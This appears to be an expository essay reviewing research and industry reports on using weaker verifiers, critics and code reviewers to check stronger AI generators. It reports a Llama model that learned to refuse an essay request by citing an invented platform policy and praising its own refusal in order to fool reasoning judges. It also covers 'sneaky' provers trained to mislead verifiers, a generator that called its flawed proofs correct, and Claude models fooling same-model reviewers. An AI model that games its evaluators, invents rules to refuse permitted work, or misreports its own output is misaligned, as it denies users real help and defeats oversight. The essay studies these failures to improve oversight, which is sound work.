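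Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then used a smaller model's score to choose answers or to train a model to give better ones, and checked how the true score changed.

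The true score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the researchers could describe the gain in true score with a short formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The constant α reflects how useful the verifier's score is at first, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes build up. The gain peaks when d reaches α/(2β) and disappears at α/β.

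Best-of-n moves along this curve slowly. Drawing 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, 100 answers give 1.9, and 60,000 give only 3.2. If the gain from a verifier peaked at 100 answers, choosing from 1,000 would still keep about 92 percent of that gain, and losing all of it would take around five million. A developer who chooses from a few dozen answers therefore has some room for error, although a worse verifier will reach its peak sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

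Training can go much further than selection because each step of reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to earn higher scores, building on the changes from earlier steps. The true score again rose and then fell, but it peaked higher than with best-of-n, so training against a verifier can work if the developer stops in time. Knowing when to stop is hard because, outside an experiment like this one, the developer sees only the verifier's score.

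Larger reward models produced higher peaks in true score, and models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also used a reward model with 12 million parameters to check generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger generator gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, so it didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes any sooner.

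That is encouraging for the first premise, because the verifier was 500 times smaller than the larger generator and still improved its answers. But the experiment compared only two generators, both from the GPT-3 series, and the true score was itself produced by a model. Gao and colleagues also found no simple law for the effect of training data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that gap by studying how much optimisation a given set of human preferences can support.

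### What generators learn from a judge they can fool

A verifier that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and Yale, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied general requests such as essay writing, which have no single correct answer. As in the earlier OpenAI work, a larger model provided the true score. In this study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated answers from 0 to 9.

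The team trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, to predict those ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a generator, which was one of three small models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Judges that scored immediately led to ordinary over-optimisation. The generators eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

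Generators trained with reasoning judges kept improving in gpt-oss-120b's ratings, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The researchers found the reason in the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that platform policy didn't allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy that banned what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

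The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, the Llama model scored 89.6 percent, above Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Liu and colleagues had already told gpt-oss-120b to watch for manipulation, and adding more specific warnings didn't help.

Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 are much stronger than the model that fooled them. A checker can be better than the generator at the task and still miss some kinds of error, and training gives the generator thousands of chances to produce one.

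Testing a judge on ordinary answers gives little warning of what will happen when a generator is trained against it. One judge with 14 billion parameters scored answers without reasoning first, using marking guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 89.7 out of 100. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 89.3. Yet training against the first led to a visible collapse in gpt-oss-120b's ratings, while training against the second led to high ratings for useless answers. A developer who trains a generator against a checker therefore needs people to read some of the results, even when every automatic score is rising.

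### How large the capability gap can be

Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so it has no such opportunity to learn. The remaining limit is how well the checker can tell a capable generator's right answers from its wrong ones. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) reports that several weak verifiers together can improve a stronger generator's results. Its method adds verifiers as well as answers, and each verifier judges a different aspect of an answer. The method also worked when the generator's own base model served as every verifier, so some of the benefit may come from asking several questions about the same answer.

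Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined the gap in more detail in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, each check answers from all 15, including its own. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. For each pair, they measured how often the verifier accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

Question difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged correct answers. Verifiers often tried to solve the problem themselves and compared their result with the given answer. On hard problems their own solution was more likely to be wrong, so they rejected more correct answers. This makes the ceiling for hard questions even lower than a calculation with a fixed verifier would suggest.

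The generator's strength mainly affected how well verifiers caught wrong answers. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, the test used problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. Weak generators tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong ones might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which made the wrong answer look correct.

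These figures greatly affect how likely a passed answer is to be right. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer. If a weak generator is right 40 percent of the time and 32 percent of its wrong answers pass, checking raises its accuracy by 28 points, to 68 percent. If a strong generator is right 80 percent of the time and 83 percent of its wrong answers pass, checking raises its accuracy by only 3 points, to 83 percent.

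This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more false passes, because the two teams measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passed answers that were wrong, while Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that passed. The first measure depends partly on how often the generator makes mistakes. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them gets past the verifier.

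Checking can therefore help a weak generator catch up with a strong one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. This helps a company with a small generator and a strong verifier, but the argument for a negative alignment tax depends on gains with a strong generator and a weak verifier.

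Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller verifier. The smaller one was nearly as useful on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong generators, but in those cases the gains from either verifier were about 10 points at most. Checking helped more on problems of medium difficulty, where a verifier's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them, so a less capable checker loses the most benefit on those problems.

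Training can partly make up for a verifier's small size. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to judge programs without running them. Each verifier had to pick the only fully correct program from a set of two to five written by the same generator. The training programs came from small generators, and the incorrect ones failed at least half of their tests. The researchers then tested the verifiers on programs from larger generators, incorrect programs that passed 70 to 90 percent of their tests, and programs altered to mislead the verifier.

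Small verifiers gained most from learning on their own latest attempts, while those with 14 billion parameters gained most from writing out their reasoning. Reasoning was especially important when the incorrect programs were nearly right. Letting a verifier judge the same programs several times and combining its verdicts gave only modest gains and couldn't replace good training. For the largest verifiers, one training method came close to the best results at less than a fifth of the cost.

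One verifier that didn't write out its reasoning picked the right program 38.8 percent of the time when the generators were familiar and 40.5 percent when they were stronger, compared with 32.1 percent for random guessing. Stronger generators apparently didn't reduce its accuracy, but that evaluation included only incorrect programs that failed at least half of their tests, which left out the subtle mistakes that make strong generators hard to check. Parameter counts may also exaggerate the gap in ability, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues started from models already trained to reason, while some of the larger generators were older models without that training.

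None of these experiments used a generator released in 2026. The closest evidence is Redwood Research's report that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that year, sometimes fooled reviewers running the same model. If mistakes keep getting more convincing as generators improve, a small verifier that works well today may help little with next year's generator.

### What the first two premises require

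The first premise holds when the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones, on the buyer's questions and with the buyer's generator. The second requires a large enough difference between those two rates. To raise a generator's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent, a checker must pass right answers at least 2.1 times as often as wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B easily met that ratio when checking Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers. But it passed so many of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers that its ratio there could not have been higher than 1.2, which would raise accuracy from 90 to just under 92 percent.

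A developer can estimate both rates by collecting answers from its own generator, finding out which are right and comparing those results with the verifier's verdicts. Averages can hide the questions where the verifier fails, so easy and hard questions need separate estimates. The developer also needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the generator. False alarms do less damage than false passes here, because the generator can usually produce another answer.

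The second premise also depends on how heavily the developer optimizes against the verifier's scores. Choosing among a few answers is relatively safe if the verifier has done well on similar ones. To choose among thousands, the developer needs evidence that true accuracy is still rising as the number of answers grows. Training the generator on the verifier's scores requires even more evidence, because good verdicts on today's answers are only weak evidence of how well the verifier will judge the answers the generator learns to write.

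### A weak checker that did impose a tax

A developer can train the generator to write answers that are easier to check, rather than improve the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), an OpenAI team that included Leike, tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They focused on legibility, which is how easily a person or another model can tell whether a solution is correct.

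OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get the right answers to school maths problems, with no reward for clarity. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, and it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, much of its writing was unintelligible even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became less accurate as the model's training went on. According to OpenAI's post about the work, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

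The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a much smaller verifier. Depending on its instructions, the prover plays either a helpful role, where it earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, or a sneaky role, where it earns them for convincing the verifier with wrong ones. Each round first trains the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds, and then trains the prover against the new verifier. If the game works, the verifier becomes harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that a sneaky one can't easily imitate.

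Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover solved more problems correctly, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which wrote clearly but made many more mistakes. The benefit to people was surprising because the prover had trained only against a small model.

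The helpful prover became more legible, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. The team called this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model, a tax of 20 points. The game improved accuracy over the original model, so the tax would be negative against that baseline. But a company choosing between training methods could have had the more accurate model, so the 20-point tax is the relevant figure for that company.

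The game worked only with a certain range of verifiers. Those trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced inaccurate provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did no better on legibility, although the prover stayed accurate. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings, but they suspected the smallest verifier was unable to do the task. They also thought a sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

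Part of the tax may come from using the same text to find the answer and to prove it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two. Kim and Lee did so by training one model to solve the problem and another, which they called the translator, to rewrite the solution for the verifier while keeping the final answer. In their experiment, the solver and translator both started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

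The solver alone was right 57.0 percent of the time, and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A prover trained with a method similar to the original game's reached only 22.3 percent under the same conditions, though Kim and Lee noted that it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the difference. Translation almost eliminated the tax on accuracy, but the developer has to generate a second text for every answer. Kim and Lee didn't ask people to judge the translations, so it isn't known whether they are as easy to check as the solutions from the original game.

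## Critics and reviewers that find errors for someone else to fix

A verifier can only choose among answers the generator has already written. A critic describes what is wrong with an answer so that the generator or a person can repair it, and the repaired answer can be better than any of the originals. This only works if the error can be repaired. Pointing out a missing case in a proof does not improve the proof if nobody can prove that case.

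Critique can also require less of the checker than selection does. A verifier that scores a 300-line program has to be roughly right about the whole program. A critic can be useful by noticing one line that lets one customer read another's files, even if it could not have written any of the program. Whoever makes the repair can then check the claim, which usually takes much less work than finding the fault. If the critic misses a fault, the work is no worse than it was before. Critics can therefore be wrong more often than verifiers and still be useful, because a verifier's mistakes go straight into the final answer.

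The drawback is that someone has to read every report, including the false alarms. Recall is the share of real faults that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Suppose a batch of code contains 20 faults. A cautious critic reports 10 problems, 9 of them real, so its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 45 percent. When told to be thorough, it reports 40 problems, 16 of them real, so its recall rises to 80 percent and its precision falls to 40 percent.

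Only 7 of the 30 extra reports are real, or 23 percent, which is lower than that average. They are worth reading if that share is higher than the time it takes to check one report divided by the time saved by catching one fault. If a check takes 10 minutes and catching a fault saves two hours, the threshold is about 8 percent, and the thorough critic is the better choice. If catching a fault saves only 20 minutes, the threshold is 50 percent, and the cautious critic is better.

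This calculation assumes that the reader judges every report correctly. In practice, people who have seen many false alarms may stop reading.

### OpenAI's self-critique experiment

OpenAI began training critics because RLHF depends on people noticing what is wrong with a model's answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critics on summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. They trained the same model to write and criticise the summaries, so that the critic would have access to the same learned information as the writer.

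People then looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50 percent more faults. They criticised 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent when they worked alone.

To test whether readers were accepting bad criticisms, the researchers included summaries that people had written with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Readers found that flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 percent of assisted readers' criticisms to be valid, close to the 73 percent for unassisted readers. However, most of the additional faults that readers found with help were minor, and the task was easy enough for a person to finish in about ten minutes.

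The larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, while the smallest showed little or no improvement. But critique had no clear advantage over other uses of the same amount of computing. Writing eight new summaries and choosing the best did about as well, and rewriting a summary several times without critique, then choosing the best version, seemed to do better.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention. Each model estimated the probability that a summary contained a flaw, and the researchers used these estimates to choose between two summaries. They then made the same choice using the critiques, with people judging how serious each reported flaw was. The estimates led to better choices, and the difference didn't shrink as the models grew.

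OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes this gap as particularly important for supervising models that might hide information. The evidence for the gap is mixed. Its estimated size may partly reflect clues such as writing style, which can predict a poor summary without identifying any fault in it. The gap was also reversed on addition problems and reading comprehension questions, where critiques were the better guide.

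### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written for real users.

Most answers don't contain a serious, known fault, so it's hard to tell a good critique from one that only sounds plausible. The OpenAI team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should catch. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

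Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on the inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They tended to write fewer comments than the models, and some didn't know the software libraries involved.

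CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, which gave it an advantage on that test. The team also used natural bugs, which were mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already noticed. Contractors preferred the model's critiques of these bugs to human ones 63 percent of the time. This second test probably favoured people, since it left out every natural bug that the original human rater had missed.

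CriticGPT invented faults and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. The researchers could adjust how often this happened by generating many critiques of each answer and giving longer ones a bonus when choosing among them. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also made more false claims. The researchers didn't know which setting would help most in training a better generator, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

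A person working with the critic could improve on this trade-off. In one condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those from people working alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own reviews and contained fewer invented faults. Contractors deleted comments often and added new ones less often, so they mainly improved precision.

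CriticGPT was also useful outside code, even though most of its criticisms didn't lead to a much lower rating. It reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because the 24 percent covers only answers that it had flagged.

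McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code, not changes spread across many files. They also assumed that catching more bugs in training data would lead to a better model, but did not train one to test this.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Companies now use critics on large software projects, where programmers submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that others review before it joins the main code. In Anthropic's Code Review, released in March 2026, several AI agents look for bugs in a pull request at the same time. The system then tries to confirm each finding, drops those it can't confirm, and ranks the rest by severity.

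According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), 16 percent of the company's own pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced the system, and 54 percent did afterwards. Anthropic doesn't specify who wrote the earlier comments, though ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'* attributes them to human reviewers. Anthropic also reported that code output per engineer had grown 200 percent in a year. Human reviewers may therefore have been unusually stretched, which would make 16 percent a low baseline.

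The rise to 54 percent shows that pull requests are getting more attention, but it doesn't show how many of the comments caught real bugs. As evidence of precision, Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. That figure may undercount false alarms, since an engineer who ignores one might not bother to mark it. One example fits the idea that a fault can be hard to find and easy to confirm. A one-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer fixed it and said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

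The best available figure for recall comes from a retrospective analysis. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had escaped the company's checks at the time, so catching a third of them would be a gain. The figure doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

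Anthropic published more figures in November 2026, when it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that combines Code Review with automatic repair and, if a team allows it, automatic approval. On the team that develops Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September. The share that the team later undid fell by more than 40 percent. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked the company's own figures.

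A falling share of reverted changes is better evidence of quality than a rising number of comments, but the number of bad changes that get through can still rise. For example, if the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5 percent of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3 percent, the number of reverted changes would have risen from 50 to 60. September's changes may also have had less time to cause trouble before Anthropic counted the reverts.

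It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from review. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, Anthropic describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". One of the new agents repairs failed tests and resolves conflicts between changes, which could raise the number of merged pull requests even if the reviewer found nothing. Better code from the generator would also reduce reverts. Writing code faster can raise the number of merges without any new reviewer. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* had already reported a 67 percent rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day as the company's staff adopted Claude Code. A fair test would give all teams the same generator but only some of them the reviewer.

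### Specialist reviewers at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built its own AI code review system after trying commercial ones. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how engineers first gave a language model the changed lines of code and asked it to find bugs. The model invented syntax errors and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it.

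The replacement uses up to seven specialist reviewers for areas such as security, performance, documentation and the company's own engineering rules. A coordinator, also a language model, removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. It can also block a change if it finds a serious problem. By April 2026, the system had reviewed tens of thousands of proposed changes.

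Cloudflare credits the new system with "impressive accuracy", but it built both this system and the first attempt, and the comparison between them is its own description. The specialists can open other files and search the code, whereas the first model saw only the changed lines. They also have narrower instructions, and the coordinator filters their findings. Any one of these changes could account for much of the improvement, so Cloudflare's experience doesn't show that dividing the work among specialists caused it.

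### Scouts and reviewers at DoorDash

The delivery company DoorDash has published much more detailed measurements. Its production system divides review between two models. A scout reads the whole change and flags suspicious places, and a reviewer investigates the strongest leads and drops those that don't hold up. The scout can raise many false alarms because the reviewer reads them before any engineer does.

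DoorDash tested this arrangement on DashBench, a collection of past pull requests. The main comparison uses 105 of them, including some with almost no real faults and some that engineers later had to undo or urgently fix. To decide which findings were real, the company compared the judgements of the engineers who wrote the code, the original findings and a language model's verdicts. Staff examined the evidence when these disagreed. They found that the engineers were often wrong about their own code, so precision figures based only on whether engineers accept a comment may be unreliable.

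The table shows some of the results. Precision and recall are weighted by severity, so a critical fault counts eight times as much as a minor one. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Fable are Anthropic models, GPT 5.5 is from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.6 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Scout | Reviewer | Real findings | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT 5.5 | 164 | 84.1 | 30.7 |
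| GPT 5.5 | GPT 5.5 | 276 | 91.5 | 19.9 |
| None | Claude Opus 4.8 | 115 | 89.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 226 | 80.8 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 396 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 504 | 87.0 | 53.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 537 | 89.2 | 65.2 |

DoorDash emphasizes the comparison between its production system, which pairs a Sonnet 4.6 scout with an Opus 4.8 reviewer, and GPT 5.5 working alone. Those systems also use different reviewer models, so comparing the production system with Opus 4.8 alone better isolates the scout's effect. Adding the scout raised recall from 20.2 to 53.6 percent and lowered precision by less than 3 points. But the pair took about 12 minutes per pull request, compared with less than two for Opus alone, so some of the gain may come from spending more time on the problem rather than from dividing the work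 between models. Differences in tools and background information may also have contributed.

Adding a scout didn't always help. With GPT 5.5 in both roles, the number of real findings rose from 164 to 276, but weighted recall fell from 30.7 to 19.9 percent. The additional findings must have been mostly minor or duplicates.

The production system's lead over GPT 5.5 alone also shrinks if only serious faults count. It found 25 of the 40 critical faults to GPT 5.5's 15, but 68 of the 136 faults in the next category to GPT 5.5's 76. Across both categories, the production system's recall was 52.8 percent and GPT 5.5's was 51.7 percent. Most of the production system's advantage came from medium and minor faults, which some buyers may not consider worth the extra reading.

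DoorDash was measuring its own product, but its figures are more credible because it published results in which another combination did better. All the recall figures are probably too high, because they count only faults that DoorDash already knew about and had confirmed. The company also warns that running the same system again produces additional valid findings, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

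### Proof checking in DeepSeekMath-V2

Programmers can often confirm a reported bug by running the code, but a mathematical proof in ordinary language can't be tested that way. Marking the final answer doesn't help either if the task is to prove a statement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic to check such proofs.

Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The critic learned to list the faults in a proof and then predict its score. But it could earn full marks for giving a bad proof a low score even if it had invented the faults it listed.

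The team closed the loophole with a second checker, which judged whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. Training the critic with this feedback raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker also supplied those quality ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. As in a software team, a second reader confirmed faults that would have been harder to find from scratch.

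The generator began as a copy of the critic, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The researchers therefore changed the reward so that 76 percent depended on the proof and 24 percent on the honesty and accuracy of the generator's assessment. A generator that claimed a worthless proof was perfect earned nothing, but one that correctly explained why its proof was worthless could earn 24 percent of the full reward.

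After this training, the generator could improve its proofs by criticising and rewriting them. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average proof score rose as the team allowed more attempts in sequence, up to eight. DeepSeek's own critic gave those scores, so they could also have risen because the rewrites made errors harder for it to detect.

The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts marked the proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, then used the critiques to write new proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The search used an enormous amount of computing, so the results don't isolate the contribution of the critiques,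 but they show that criticism and repair can work at a very high level on material that no program can mark.

### How capable the critics were

Most of these critics were about as capable as the generators they checked. Saunders and colleagues used one model for both jobs, as did Shao and colleagues in their final system. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. At Anthropic, Claude wrote most of the code it reviews. Cloudflare's and DoorDash's reviewers check changes that engineers submit, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so there is no single generator to compare them with.

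The critics were often weak in the sense that many of their reports were wrong. CriticGPT was useful despite frequent false alarms, and even DoorDash's production system made 107 false reports out of 611. These results support the second premise of the argument for a negative alignment tax, that checking can improve performance despite the checker's mistakes, at least when a capable reader filters them out. They don't support the first premise, which requires the checker to be less capable than the generator.

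The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which paired critics and writers of different sizes, gives some reason to doubt that a much smaller critic would do as well. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and their summaries were harder to criticise, so a small critic checking a large writer had both disadvantages. When critic and writer increased in size together, the critic improved more than the writer.

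Specialised training can make up for some of the difference. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. The estimate is a simple extrapolation, and it compares two critics rather than a critic with a generator. Still, it suggests that a company with a small model should train it for reviewing before concluding that it is too weak for the job.

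## Whether a different model adds more than a second run of the same one

A company that already uses one checker can add a second by running the same model again or by using a different one. The third premise is that a different model adds more. That depends on how often the two checkers make the same mistakes.

The earlier generator is right 30 percent of the time, and the verifier passes 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Suppose the developer now accepts an answer only if two verifiers with these pass rates both approve it. Out of 1,000 answers, the first verifier passes 240 right ones and 140 wrong ones. The table shows what happens to those 380 answers with three different second verifiers.

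| Second verifier | Right answers both pass | Wrong answers both pass | Accuracy of passed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 240 | 140 | 63 |
| Repeats 60 percent of the first's false passes | 192 | 84 | 70 |
| Independent of the first | 192 | 28 | 87 |

Adding a second verifier raises accuracy from 63 to 87 percent if it is independent of the first, and not at all if it is identical. The verifier in the middle row judges right answers independently but also passes 60 percent of the wrong answers the first one passed, so it yields only about a quarter of that gain. If it passed 80 percent of them, accuracy would not improve, because it would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate.

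The pair in the middle row has correlated errors, which means that the two models are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. Their pass rates predict 28 shared false passes, and they have 84. (Weaver's method of weighting verifiers assumes that this doesn't happen.)

A second run of the same language model is only partly independent of the first. It can catch an error that the first run missed by chance, but it will rarely catch errors in the model's blind spots, the kinds of error that the model misses nearly every time.

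### One report is enough

Unlike a pair of verifiers that must agree, a group of code reviewers can catch a bug with one correct report. GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the AI coding assistant Copilot, uses this to explain why Copilot now runs several reviewers on each change. In its example, a reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular bug, two independent runs have an 84 percent chance, and three have a 94 percent chance (reported in 송, 2026, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*).

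This is the same formula as pass@k, and it is too optimistic for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each bug in half of a collection and a 30 percent chance of finding each of the rest. It still finds 60 percent on average, but a second run raises the total to 75 percent, not the 84 that the formula predicts, and a third raises it to 83, not 94. The later runs mostly find the easy bugs again. GitHub also reports that the benefit of repeating one reviewer falls after the third run, because each model has bugs that it rarely catches however many times it runs.

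A different model that also finds 60 percent of the bugs could replace the second run. If the bugs it finds easy have nothing to do with the ones the first model finds easy, the two together find 84 percent. If its strengths are the exact reverse of the first model's, they find 93 percent.

If two models had unrelated strengths, adding a reviewer that finds only 38 percent of bugs would help as much as a second run of the one that finds 60 percent. This is the best theoretical case for using varied checkers that are less capable than the generator. It fails if the weaker model finds only the easy bugs that the stronger one already catches, so it depends on how different real models are.

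### Reward models from different starting points

Researchers had already tried using several reward models to check each answer and combining their scores. This was meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator learns to exploit errors in the reward model it is trained against. An ensemble should be harder to exploit because a bad answer has to get a high score from most of the models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of varying the models in an ensemble of reward models. Developers pretrain a reward model on general text, then fine-tune it more briefly on human preferences. A number called a seed controls the random choices in each stage. In some ensembles the models had different pretraining seeds, while in others they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

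Both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model, and those whose models had different pretraining did better than the others. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. In some cases every model in the ensemble made similar errors, so the generator could exploit all of them.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some of these attempts. In one design, several small scoring layers share a single model, which saves compute but leaves the members with most of their parameters in common. In another, each member has its own small set of adjustments to the shared model, and a comparison found that this design resisted reward hacking better. Saving compute therefore tends to weaken the ensemble, because the members that take the least compute to add are usually the most alike.

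A model from another company should differ far more than the same model with a new seed, because its developer chose the data and training methods separately. Several research teams have measured how much this difference helps.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Counting how often two models agree isn't a good measure of similarity, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both be wrong on 1 percent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

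similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 70 percent of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would choose the right option on 49 percent of questions and the same wrong option on 3 percent, so the expected agreement is 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, their similarity is (76 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. Two models that each split their probability almost evenly between the same two options therefore count as similar even if their final choices differ.

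Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a judge favours models that resemble it. They had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to questions from the academic test MMLU-Pro, without showing the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, though, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

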